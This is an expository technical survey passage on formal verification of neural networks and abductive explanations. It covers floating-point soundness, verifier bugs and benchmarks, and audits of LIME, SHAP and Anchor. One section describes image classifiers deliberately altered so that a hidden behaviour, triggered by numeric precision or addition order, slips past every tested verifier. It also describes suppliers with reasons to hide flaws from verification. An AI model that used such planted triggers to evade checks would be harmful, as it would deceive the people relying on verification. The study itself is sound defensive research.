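Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if every property it verifies holds for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if every property it verifies holds for the network as deployed, with a particular precision, rounding rule and order of operations. If the order varies between runs, a single input can have several possible outputs, and a verified property must hold for all of them.

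Neither kind of soundness implies the other. Rounding can turn a small positive lead into a negative one, breaking a property that holds in exact arithmetic. It can also turn a slightly negative lead into 0, which removes a counterexample because Szász and colleagues count a lead of 0 as satisfying the property.

Their two main propositions concern interval bound propagation on the simplest possible function, a sum of fixed numbers. A careful implementation rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. By Proposition 6.1, the resulting interval always contains the exact sum, whatever order the verifier adds the numbers in. Under the same proposition, if the verifier uses the order that gives the deployed network's smallest possible output, its lower limit is no higher than any possible output. Likewise, if it uses the order that gives the largest, its upper limit is no lower than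 any possible output. When deployment always follows one known order, that order gives both the smallest and the largest output, so a verifier that follows it in the same precision is practically sound.

By Proposition 6.2, if a deployed network may add numbers in any order, there are numbers and an order for the verifier to add them in such that the verifier's interval leaves out a possible output. For example, take 2^24, 1 and 1 in single precision. A verifier that starts with 1 + 1 gets 2, then 2^24 + 2, which single precision can represent. No rounding occurs, so the interval contains only 16,777,218. A deployed network that starts with 2^24 + 1 rounds the sum to 2^24, does the same after adding the other 1, and outputs 16,777,216. The verifier's interval therefore contains the exact sum but not the network's output. If the verifier had used the network's order, its outward rounding would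 have given an interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,220, which contains both results.

A verifier could use the worst order of addition, but Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. They prove that neither adding the numbers from largest to smallest nor sorting them by absolute value always gives the smallest output. Tighter methods don't help either, because the linear bounds of CROWN reduce to plain intervals on a sum of fixed numbers.

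### Ten verifier configurations and a planted behaviour

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues started with an MNIST handwritten-digit classifier that earlier researchers had trained to resist small changes in brightness. They made five altered versions, each with a planted behaviour that corrupts the predictions only in certain deployment environments. The trigger is the precision in two versions and the order of addition in the other three. The altered networks classify 98.11% of the test images correctly outside the triggering environments and 0.11% inside them. The images in that 0.11% are ones that the original network got wrong.

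They then ran eight verification methods on the first 100 MNIST test images, trying β-CROWN with three combinations of hardware and precision, which made ten configurations in total. For the precision test, they gave each configuration a network that misbehaves in the precision the verifier does not use. A verifier passed only if it certified none of the 100 images.

| Test | Environments in which accuracy fell to 0.11% | Configurations that missed the behaviour |
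|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easiest | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

In the easiest order test, exact arithmetic also triggers the planted behaviour, so a theoretically sound verifier must detect it. The four configurations that passed the harder test were versions of DeepPoly and DeepZ. Szász and colleagues attribute their success to luck, since these programs may compute wider intervals than the others or happen to add in a helpful order.

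The result for the hardest test needs some caution because none of the eight environments triggered the behaviour in that network, so the drop to 0.11% comes entirely from the other tests. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should catch the behaviour anyway, because it is very hard to list all the orders that a complex system might use. The precision test is more worrying in practice, because every configuration missed the behaviour and running a network in a different precision is enough to trigger it.

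The experiment mainly shows that a verifier's "yes" is not a statement about the deployed network, since the verifiers had no information about how the network would run. Ordinary testing is not a reliable substitute either. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, the network from the easiest order test fell to 0.11% when it handled one image at a time but stayed at 98.11% when it handled ten at a time, so testing it only in batches of ten would have missed the failure.

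### Ordinary networks and altered ones

Planted behaviour shows what an attacker can do, but it gives little evidence of how honestly trained networks behave. Murray studied both, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues. The certifier has been formally proved correct and calculates with exact fractions, so neither a programming error nor rounding in the certifier can explain a false certificate.

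The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how fast the lead of the predicted class can change as the input changes. If the lead at an input x is greater than L times ε, no input within ε of x can have a different class. L is usually larger than necessary, but Murray found that the extra margin isn't enough to absorb the rounding errors. For each of three image classifiers, he collected 30 certified inputs, each with a close neighbour that the network, run in single precision, puts in another class.

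These failures occurred only at tiny distances, between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6. At the distances researchers normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search starting from ordinary test images found no false certificates. Murray then changed some of the weights to magnify the rounding errors. The altered digit classifier remained 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. The search also found 204 false certificates for a similarly altered classifier of clothing pictures and 370 for one of small photographs, or 7.9% of its certificates. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

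Rounding therefore seems unlikely to invalidate a guarantee at a useful distance for an honestly trained network in single precision. That conclusion doesn't extend to networks from untrusted sources. Jia and Rinard describe an organisation that accepts outside networks because they have been verified as robust, which gives a supplier a reason to hide flaws from the verifier.

### Verifying what the computer computes

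Murray repairs the Lipschitz certificate by adding an allowance for rounding. A Lipschitz constant for the rounded network would not work, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Instead he keeps the constant for the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately. Let m be the lead that the computer reports at x. The exact lead at x is at least m − E1, where E1 bounds the rounding error there. Within ε of x, the exact lead falls by at most Lε. At any of these nearby inputs, the reported lead is at most E2 below the exact one. The certificate is therefore valid if

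m − Lε − E1 − E2 > 0.

Suppose m is 0.5, L is 2 and ε is 0.2. The old certificate then holds with 0.1 to spare, so the new one also holds if the two rounding errors add up to less than 0.1. Murray also checks that no intermediate value becomes too large for the computer to store.

The method rejects all the false certificates that Murray had found, and it certifies nothing at the standard distances for the altered networks. Its error bound holds for any order of addition, so it removes the difficulty behind Proposition 6.2 for the networks it covers. The loss in certified inputs depends heavily on the task. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified in single precision. The last column shows how much Murray regains by also running the network in double precision and measuring the difference.

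| Network | Ignoring rounding | With worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS-1024 (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The method's evaluation covers only fully connected ReLU networks, and the method certifies nothing in half precision, which has just 11 binary digits. It assumes standard rounding, so it doesn't cover specialised hardware routines that round differently. Murray has machine-checked proofs of the theory, but the program that applies it is ordinary Python.

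Other verifiers also account for rounding. Murray describes DeepPoly and DeepZ as sound for floating-point execution, yet both missed the planted behaviour in the precision test and the hardest order test of Szász and colleagues. This is probably because a verifier can account for rounding in one precision and one order without accounting for it in others.

A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network. Murray mentions two projects that translate networks into C and pass them to general software verifiers that model floating-point operations. A proof then holds for the network as it runs, not just for its formula, provided that the compiler and the processor keep the code's order of operations. This approach does not yet scale well. One project's benchmark includes networks of up to 170,000 parameters, smaller than any of Murray's, and the software verifiers solve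 few of its queries.

Developers can also make a deployed system easier to verify by always using the same precision, rounding rule and order of operations. Interval bounds can then cover its output, by Proposition 6.1. The guarantee applies only to that system, and a new library or batch size may invalidate it. Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the dependence on order by storing values as whole-number multiples of a fixed unit. Sums of whole numbers are the same in any order as long as they don't exceed the available range. If the bank counted its points in tenths, applicant 111 would always score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and would never exceed the threshold of 6. Szász and colleagues consider this a promising route to practical soundness, and Jia and Rinard recommend quantized networks, which use low-precision numbers throughout. But conversion changes the network, so the verifier has to examine the converted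 version.

### Bugs, benchmarks and checkable proofs

All these remedies assume that the verifier works as its designers intended. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests this assumption. The original version of the benchmark has 26 small networks, trained with 206 hidden counterexamples that strong attacks fail to find. It also includes a similar number of ordinary queries, so that developers can't assume every "yes" is wrong. The version used in the 2025 annual competition left out the ordinary queries.

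The original benchmark exposed errors in three well-known verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both produced false proofs for all ten hidden counterexamples in two networks that use average pooling, which replaces small patches of values with their averages. Both relied on a library that wrongly assumed these patches never overlap or leave gaps. The developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, produced 29 false proofs on three other networks, and its developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with an outside solver.

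The competition usually detects false proofs by comparing verifiers with each other. The shared library shows how this check can fail, since two verifiers that contain the same mistake can agree on a wrong answer. Even a well-designed benchmark finds only the bugs that its networks trigger, and passing it doesn't prove that a verifier's other answers are correct.

A proof-producing verifier records its reasoning so that a separate, simpler program can check each "yes" answer. For the network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which can be verified with a single split at x = 0, the proof could list the two cases and the inequalities that show y is positive in each. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole region and that the inequalities follow, using exact fractions if necessary. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases, and a correct checker will reject any false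 proof that results from an error in the verifier's search or arithmetic.

Omri Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in 2022. Zhou and colleagues object that such a system works only for the verifier it was built for and cannot test the many others. The approach is spreading, though, and NeuralSAT's developers have published their own method. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal. On that year's regular benchmarks, they counted 94 incorrect answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN, which had none the year before. As in 2025, these counts include any "no" without a valid counterexample.

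A proof about a network in exact arithmetic doesn't cover the deployed program, which rounds, even if the proof checker is flawless. Murray's false certificates came from a certifier that already had a formal proof of correctness. The proof has to account for the program's rounding, as Murray's revised inequality does.

The competition's rules leave the same gap. Verifiers usually prove properties of the exact network, but the organisers check counterexamples by running the network in floating-point arithmetic. Since 2026 they have used a fixed version of the software on a processor chosen by the verifier's developers. A counterexample can overturn another tool's "yes" only if it violates the property in that run, with no tolerance allowed. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in borderline cases can still depend on how the computer runs the network. A verifier could therefore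 lose 150 points for a correct proof about the exact network because of a counterexample that exists only through rounding.

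## The abductive explainer of Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) explain a single decision by combining a verifier's answers to a series of questions, each about one region of inputs. Their method works for any classifier that one can write as constraints for an automated solver. If the solver always answers correctly, the explanation is sufficient and minimal.

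### From a classifier to a formula

The method uses a formula M for the classifier, a set L of literals for the input and a formula P for the prediction. A literal here is a statement that one feature has a particular value. For loan applicant 111, they are:

- M: y = 1 exactly when x1 = 1, or x2 = 1 and x3 = 1
- L: x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 1
- P: y = 1

M and L together entail P, meaning that P is true whenever M and L are both true. The explainer looks for a minimal subset of L that, together with M, still entails P. Such a subset is a minimal sufficient set of features.

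Solvers usually test whether formulas can all be true at once, so the explainer checks entailment by testing for a contradiction. A subset of L entails P, given M, exactly when the subset, M and the negation of P contradict each other. Suppose the explainer fixes x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 and adds y = 0, the negation of P. M forces y to be 1, so the solver finds a contradiction, which amounts to a verifier's "yes". If the explainer fixes only x2 = 1 and again adds y = 0, the solver can satisfy everything by setting x1 and x3 to 0, which gives applicant 010 as a counterexample.

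For neural networks, Ignatiev and his co-authors use an encoding by Fischetti and Jo that turns each ReLU into a few linear constraints. For a ReLU whose input is the weighted sum t, the encoding introduces two non-negative numbers p and s and requires t = p − s. A binary variable z forces p to be 0 if z = 1 and s to be 0 if z = 0. If t is −3, z must be 1, because z = 0 would make p equal −3. So p is 0 and s is 3. If t is 2, the same reasoning gives z = 0, p = 2 and s = 0. In both cases p equals ReLU(t), so the encoding is exact and a complete solver can answer every query. The final softmax step, which turns scores into probabilities, needs no encoding because it never changes which score is highest.

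### Prime implicants

Logicians already called these minimal sets prime implicants. An implicant of a formula is a combination of literals that makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take. It is prime if removing any literal means it is no longer an implicant. The formula for approval, x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3), has two prime implicants, x1 and x2 ∧ x3. The formula for refusal also has two, ¬x1 ∧ ¬x2 and ¬x1 ∧ ¬x3.

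The abductive explanations of a decision are the prime implicants of its class that the input satisfies. Applicant 111 satisfies both prime implicants for approval, but 011 satisfies only x2 ∧ x3, so it has only one explanation. The refused applicant 010 satisfies only ¬x1 ∧ ¬x3, so the explanation is that the applicant has no guarantor and is in arrears.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, reached the same notion independently. A Bayesian network classifier derives the probability of each class from a graph of dependencies. They compile it into a decision diagram that tests the features in a fixed order. One of their two types of explanation is a minimal set of features whose current values are sufficient for the class. According to Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*,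 "PI-explanation", "abductive explanation" and "sufficient reason" are three names for this idea.

Compilation into a diagram happens once, before anyone asks for an explanation, but the diagram can be exponentially large in the worst case. Ignatiev and colleagues need no diagram, but they must call a solver repeatedly to explain each decision, and any call can be slow.

Ji and Darwiche also point out a weakness in the definition when features have more than two values. In their example, a classifier classifies a patient as susceptible to a disease. She is overweight, is at least 55 and has blood type A. Her age and blood type form a sufficient reason, but blood type B would have led to the same decision. The explanation is sufficient and minimal, but it cannot convey this because it can only state "blood type = A". They therefore define a more general reason that allows sets of values, such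 as "blood type A or B".

### The deletion algorithm

To find a minimal sufficient set, the explainer starts with every feature held at its value in the input, then goes through the features once. For each feature, it uses the verifier to check whether the other features still held are sufficient on their own. If so, it frees the feature permanently; otherwise, it keeps the feature held. The result can depend on the order in which it checks the features, as applicant 111 shows.

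| Order | Feature tested | Features still held | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | {2,3} | none | free 1 |
| | 2 | {3} | 001 | keep 2 |
| | 3 | {2} | 010 | keep 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | {1,2} | none | free 3 |
| | 2 | {1} | none | free 2 |
| | 1 | none | 000 | keep 1 |

The first order returns {2,3} and the second returns {1}, the smaller of the two minimal sets. Of the six possible orders, the two that begin with feature 1 return {2,3} and the other four return {1}.

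Marques-Silva traces the algorithm back to work by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and notes that some authors find it implicit in nineteenth-century writings. He observes that it can start from any sufficient set, not just the full set. One can therefore take an explanation from another source, check that it is sufficient, and use the algorithm to remove anything redundant.

### Why the result is sufficient and minimal

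If the verifier is sound, the set of held features stays sufficient throughout the run, so the final set is sufficient. The set starts with every feature, which makes it sufficient at the start. The algorithm frees a feature only after the verifier returns "yes" for the remaining set, and soundness guarantees that this set is sufficient too. The proof uses soundness at every "yes" and does not use completeness.

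To show that the returned set S is minimal, let j be any feature in S. When the algorithm tested j, its current set W contained all of S, and the verifier did not return "yes" for W without j. If the verifier proves every true property, W without j was not sufficient, so some input that agrees with the explained instance on those features breaks the property. That input also agrees with the instance on S without j, which is a subset of W without j, so S without j is not sufficient either. Therefore no single feature can be removed from S, and Marques-Silva's result about single removals implies that no group of features can be removed.

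The second argument requires the verifier to be complete, meaning that it proves every true property, each time the algorithm keeps a feature. One pass is then enough, because freeing other features later cannot make a kept feature redundant. If the verifier stops at a time limit, the second argument fails, but the proof of sufficiency still holds.

Both proofs assume that the verifier always answers correctly, but Ignatiev and colleagues used CPLEX, a commercial optimiser that works in floating-point arithmetic. Their guarantee of sufficiency therefore depends on how CPLEX handles rounding errors. Attackers have exploited such errors in other verifiers built on optimisation software.

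### Minimal and smallest sets

Finding a minimal set takes one query per feature. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) stress the practical importance of needing so few queries in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*. Each query can still be hard to answer, as it is with neural networks.

Finding a smallest sufficient set is harder still. To decide whether some sufficient set has at most k features, one must determine whether there exists a set of that size such that every input that agrees with it receives the same class. This involves a search over sets and, for each set, a search over inputs. Problems of this form belong to Σ₂ᴾ, in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. One can check a proposed solution to an NP problem quickly, but here even checking a proposed set may require a solver. Ignatiev and colleagues cite earlier results that finding a smallest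 explanation is Σ₂ᴾ-hard in general, and their algorithm for it may need exponentially many queries.

That algorithm learns from counterexamples. Each counterexample differs from the input in certain features, and every sufficient set must include at least one of them, because otherwise the counterexample would agree with the input on the whole set and still belong to another class. The algorithm therefore computes a smallest set that includes at least one feature from each group of differences found so far, called a smallest hitting set, and uses the verifier to check whether it is sufficient.

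For applicant 111, the first proposal is the empty set. Suppose the verifier returns 000, which differs in all three features. The next proposal must contain one feature, say {2}. The verifier returns 010, which differs in features 1 and 3. If the algorithm then proposes {3}, the verifier returns 001, which differs in features 1 and 2. Only feature 1 belongs to all three sets of differing features, {1,2,3}, {1,3} and {1,2}, and {1} is sufficient. It is a smallest explanation because every sufficient set must contain at least one feature from each of these sets, which the empty set does not.

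The search for a smallest set requires more from the verifier than deletion does. Deletion treats "no" and "unknown" the same way, but the search needs a counterexample after every failed proposal, because without one nothing would change its next proposal.

### Classifiers that are easy to explain

For some families of classifiers, checking whether a set is sufficient takes polynomial time, so the deletion algorithm does too. Huang and colleagues list decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers, monotonic classifiers and some logical circuits.

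A classifier is monotonic if its class never falls when a feature's value rises. The loan classifier is an example, because a guarantor, a steady income or a clean record never turns an approval into a refusal. To check whether {2} is sufficient for applicant 111, it is enough to set the other two features to their lowest value and run the classifier once. It refuses 010, so {2} is not sufficient. If it had approved 010, it would also have approved every other applicant with a steady income. With more than two classes, such as school grades, two runs are enough, one with the free features at their lowest values and one with them at their highest. If both runs give the same class, so does every input in between.

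Even a smallest explanation is easy to find for linear classifiers, which add up points for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) gives an algorithm that runs in log-linear time, roughly the time it takes to sort a list. The loan rule shows why sorting helps. It is equivalent to giving two points for a guarantor and one each for a steady income and a clean record, and approving totals of at least 2. Applicant 111 has 4 points and can lose 2 and still be approved. Freeing the features worth the fewest points first frees as many as possible. The income and the record are worth one point each, so freeing both uses up the surplus, and only the guarantor has to stay.

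The same paper shows that one can list all explanations of a linear classifier with polynomial delay, meaning that the time to produce each new explanation is polynomially bounded. This result covers naive Bayes classifiers, for which the earlier compilation method could take exponential time and space.

### Listing every explanation

Answering each query quickly is not enough to list all explanations, because each query concerns only one of the exponentially many sets of features. Repeating the deletion algorithm with different feature orders can in principle find every minimal set, because the algorithm returns a given minimal set if it first tests all the features outside that set. But many orders lead to the same set, and a long run of repeated results doesn't show that all the minimal sets have been found.

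Huang and colleagues make this difficulty more precise. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a sensitive feature, such as an applicant's sex, plays a part in a decision. The explainer can determine whether the feature occurs in every explanation with one query, by fixing all the other features and checking whether they are sufficient for the decision. Determining whether it occurs in at least one explanation is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers, even though each query takes only one or two runs of the classifier. Both questions are easy for decision trees.

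A similar gap exists in automated theorem proving. If f(a) and f(b) differ, then a and b differ. A standard set of rules for reasoning about equality can confirm this by deriving a contradiction once a = b is added, but the rules do not derive it from the premise alone. In *A Superposition Calculus for Abductive Reasoning*, Echenim and Peltier (2014) modify these rules to make them deductive-complete, meaning that they generate every consequence that uses a chosen set of constants.

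Their motivation comes from program verification. When a solver finds that two ways of inserting elements b and c into an array at positions i and j can give different results, it returns one set of values for which they do. A programmer would learn more from the missing assumption, either that i and j differ or that b and c are equal. Either assumption is enough to prove that the results are the same, so each is an abductive explanation in the logical sense.

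For classifiers, the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. An algorithm can use this duality to list all explanations of both kinds together. In each round, it picks a set of features that, among the explanations found so far, contains no abductive one and shares a feature with every contrastive one. It then uses the verifier to check whether the set is sufficient. If so, deletion reduces the set to a new abductive explanation. If not, changing the features outside the set can alter the class, and a similar deletion reduces those features to a new contrastive explanation.

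| Set tried for applicant 111 | Sufficient? | New explanation |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | yes | abductive: {2,3} |
| {1,2} | yes | abductive: {1} |
| {2} | no | contrastive: {1,3} |
| {3} | no | contrastive: {1,2} |

After these four rounds, no set is left to try. Any further set would have to leave out feature 1, so it would need feature 3 to hit {1,3} and feature 2 to hit {1,2}, but then it would contain {2,3}. The search therefore stops, and both lists are complete. A missing abductive explanation would itself be a set left to try, because it would hit every contrastive explanation and contain no other abductive one.

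To list every explanation of one kind, the algorithm may have to find a great many of the other kind. Suppose a bank has 20 pairs of criteria and approves anyone who meets both criteria in at least one pair. An applicant who meets all 40 criteria has 20 abductive explanations, one for each pair. To be refused, this applicant would have to fail one criterion in every pair, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, contrastive explanations. The algorithm has to find all of these before it can confirm that its list of 20 abductive explanations is complete.

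Contrastive explanations guarantee only that some change to the chosen features alters the class, not that every change does. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) strengthens them by also explaining the counterexample. For example, applicant 110 has a guarantor and a steady income but is in arrears. Losing the guarantor leads to 010, a refusal. The abductive explanation of that refusal is {1,3}, the missing guarantor and the arrears, so losing the guarantor is enough for a refusal as long as the arrears remain, whatever happens to the income. If the applicant also cleared the arrears, the bank would still approve the loan.

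### The first experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues first tested their method on 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features. The networks had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. Each dataset had between 164 and 691 samples, and the explainer had 30 minutes on a laptop to explain the network's decisions on all of them. The table shows averages for five of the datasets, with times for the faster of the two solver types they compared.

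| Dataset | Features | Size of minimal set | Size of smallest set | Seconds, minimal | Seconds, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 | 2.89 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 | 5.14 |
| glass | 9 | 7.82 | 7.68 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| backache | 32 | 19.28 | not finished | 0.85 | not finished |

The explainer found minimal sets for all 12 datasets, and they contained 60.5% of the features on average. It finished the search for smallest sets on only nine. On those nine, the smallest sets contained 52.6% of the features and the minimal ones about 58%, so the extra time reduced the sets only slightly. Explaining some decisions required every feature, while in one dataset a single feature out of 14 was enough to explain a decision.

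The voting dataset also allowed a comparison with Shih and colleagues. It records how members of the US House of Representatives voted on 16 issues, and the task is to predict their party. For one Republican, the explanations for the Bayesian network contained nine votes, while those for four neural networks contained three to five. The nine-vote explanations were the smallest possible for the Bayesian network, so the difference comes from the classifiers rather than the explainers.

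Images were much harder to explain. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons to distinguish two handwritten digits from MNIST, such as 1 and 3. A minimal explanation took about 53 seconds on average to compute and contained 64% of the 784 pixels, or roughly 500. The other type of solver produced no explanation within an hour, and neither type found a smallest explanation in that time.

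The order of deletion also mattered here. When the explainer tested pixels from the top left to the bottom right, it freed those at the top of the image and kept those at the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues concede that such an explanation is logically correct but gives users no reasonable hint about the decision. They considered the results better when the explainer first tested pixels far from the centre, or dark pixels. Even so, none of the explanations they show for a digit 1 follows its shape exactly. A 1 often fits inside the outline of a 3, so the explanation must include some of the empty pixels around the 1 to rule out a 3.

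### Progress since 2018

These results raised doubts about whether the method would ever be practical. Marques-Silva's 2022 survey describes steady progress for most other classifiers. In 2020 and 2021, researchers found polynomial-time algorithms for several families. They then found efficient encodings for some families that remain hard in theory, including decision lists, random forests and boosted trees. Many of these encodings use solvers for propositional logic, which routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. The survey still lists neural networks among the classifiers for which existing algorithms are too slow at scale.

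Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, speed up the method for neural networks by running a faster check before the solver. For each query, they first run interval bound propagation, with the held features fixed and the others free to take any value in their range. If the lower bound on the predicted class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, they free the feature without calling the solver.

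In one of their examples, x1 can range from 0 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.5. The network computes p = ReLU(x1 + x2) and q = ReLU(x1 − x2), and its two scores are p + q and p − q. At x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2, the scores are 1.4 and 0.4, so the first class wins. If x2 is free, the intervals for the scores are 1.1 to 1.7 and 0.4 to 1.0. They don't overlap, so the explanation can leave out x2. If x1 is free instead, the intervals are 0.2 to 1.4 and −0.3 to 0.9. These overlap, so the solver has to check whether the first class always wins. It doesn't, because the two scores are equal whenever x1 is 0.2 or less, so x1 has to stay in the explanation.

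Even an inconclusive interval check can simplify the solver's problem. If the intervals show that the input of a ReLU cannot change sign, the explainer can replace the ReLU with a linear formula and remove its binary variable. For the other neurons, it can often tighten the limits in the constraints. The interval check is sound but incomplete, and the explainer keeps a feature only on the basis of the complete solver's result. Both proofs therefore still apply, and the explanations are the same as those of the 2018 method.

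| Data | Hidden structure as reported | Decisions explained | 2018 method, seconds | With intervals, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 6 layers of 8 neurons | 18 | 5 | 6 |
| Sonar | 8 layers of 12 | 21 | 161 | 59 |
| Digits | 3 layers of 8 | 180 | 187 | 189 |
| Digits | 6 layers of 12 | 180 | 3,505 | 376 |
| MNIST | 4 layers of 8 | 20 | 1,456 | 2,444 |
| MNIST | 6 layers of 8 | 20 | 9,171 | 2,513 |

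The best result is a reduction of 89%, for the largest Digits network. The new method was slower on 8 of the 14 networks tested, mostly the smaller ones. On the largest MNIST network, solver time fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13. Almost all of the remaining 2,513 seconds went into other work, such as computing intervals and rewriting constraints. Gomes and colleagues call this overhead minimal, but it is now the bottleneck. Explaining one image still took about two minutes, for a network with only eight neurons in each layer.

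## Testing LIME, SHAP and Anchor against exact reasoning

An exact explainer needs a formula for the classifier and, if the classifier is a neural network, a lot of time. Heuristic explainers avoid both by running the classifier on a sample of inputs and generalising from the results. The developers of the abductive explainer used exact reasoning to check how often the features that heuristic explainers pick are sufficient for the decision.

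### Three heuristic explainers

LIME (2016) samples inputs near the one it explains and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the classifier's answers. That model's weights indicate how important each feature is. Anchor (2018), by the same developers, searches for a rule, such as "if the applicant has a guarantor, approve", that matches the classifier's answer for nearly all sampled inputs the rule covers.

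SHAP (2017) scores each feature by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This is the average change in the expected output from learning the feature's value, over all possible orders of learning the features. If all eight applicants in the loan example are equally likely, the chance of approval is 5/8. For applicant 111, learning about the guarantor first raises that chance to 1, a gain of 3/8. Learning about the guarantor second raises it from 3/4 to 1, and learning about it last changes nothing, because the income and the clean record already ensure approval. The average gain is 5/24. The other two features score 2/24 each. SHAP usually estimates these values because calculating them exactly takes too long when there are many features.

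### The audit

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested LIME and Anchor on boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees and choose the class with the highest total. They used the XGBoost library to train one model on each of five datasets, with 50 trees per class, each three tests deep. They translated each model into a formula that gives the score for every path through every tree. To check an explanation, they fixed the features listed in it and used the solver Z3 to search for an input that the model would assign to a different class.

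Anchor's rules already name a set of features, but LIME must be told how many to report, so the researchers gave it the size of a minimal sufficient set that their own explainer had found for the same input. Ignatiev (2020) added results for SHAP in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* but did not state how many top-scoring features he kept. That number can affect the result. For applicant 111, SHAP's top feature is a minimal sufficient set, while its top two include a redundant feature.

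An explanation is "optimistic" if it is insufficient, like {2} for applicant 111. It is "pessimistic" if it is sufficient but contains redundant features, like {1,2}. It is "realistic" if it is sufficient and minimal, like {1} or {2,3}. The table gives the percentages of insufficient and minimal explanations; the rest are sufficient but contain redundant features.

| Dataset | Inputs | LIME, not sufficient | SHAP, not sufficient | Anchor, not sufficient | LIME, minimal | SHAP, minimal | Anchor, minimal |
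|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3 | 70.7 | 80.5 | 30.8 | 19.1 | 17.9 |
| lending (bad loans) | 4,414 | 24.0 | 17.0 | 3.0 | 75.6 | 80.5 | 97.0 |
| recidivism (released prisoners) | 3,696 | 94.1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| compas (risk of reoffending) | 778 | 71.9 | 60.4 | 84.4 | 7.5 | 11.8 | 13.9 |
| german (credit risk) | 1,000 | 85.3 | 63.0 | 99.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

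Over all 15,467 inputs, about 61% of LIME's explanations, 58% of SHAP's and 64% of Anchor's were not sufficient. The lending data is an exception, probably because one or two features usually determine the class. Its minimal sufficient sets average 1.4 of nine features, and Anchor's rules average 1.3. On the german data, Anchor's rules average 2.2 of 21 features, but the smallest sufficient sets average 6.3, so most of the rules are too short.

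LIME was given a number of features that could be enough to force the class, so its sets did not fail because they were too short. On the recidivism data, 94.1% of them were still insufficient, so the features with the largest weights are often not the ones that force the class. LIME is also hard to compare with Anchor, which had to set its own length. LIME could still return redundant sets, because the length it was given came from a minimal set, which need not be the smallest. If the exact explainer had found {2,3} for applicant 111, LIME might have returned {1,2}, even though feature 1 alone is enough.

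### Repairing and reducing explanations

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate an insufficient explanation with a toy model that sorts animals into seven classes, using one tree per class, each testing a single feature. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor's explanation is that it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the dataset also fits this description, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. A chicken would fit too, but the model classifies any animal with feathers and no milk as a bird. The model does not use two of the four features, hair and teeth.

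To repair such an explanation, the researchers run the deletion algorithm from the full set of features but test the features outside the heuristic explanation first, which makes the heuristic's features more likely to stay. For the pit viper, the repaired explanation is that it has no feathers, milk, fins or legs but has a backbone and a tail. Milk and fins remain from Anchor's explanation.

The repaired explanation does not include venom, although it is the only feature the model uses to score the reptile class. With the six features fixed, every other class scores below −0.05. The reptile class scores −0.0445 even if the animal is not venomous, so the model predicts reptile either way.

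The repaired explanation is not always close to the original. Suppose a heuristic explains applicant 111 by {2}, the steady income. If the algorithm tests the features in the order 1, 3, 2, it returns {2,3}, which adds the clean record. If it tests them in the order 3, 1, 2, it returns {1}, which shares no features with the original. Finding the repair with the fewest changes is probably much harder, so Ignatiev and colleagues accept a repair that may not be the closest and needs only one query per feature. The guarantee comes entirely from the exact explainer, since the heuristic affects only the order of the tests.

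To reduce a redundant explanation, they start the same algorithm from the heuristic's set instead of the full set, which takes fewer queries.

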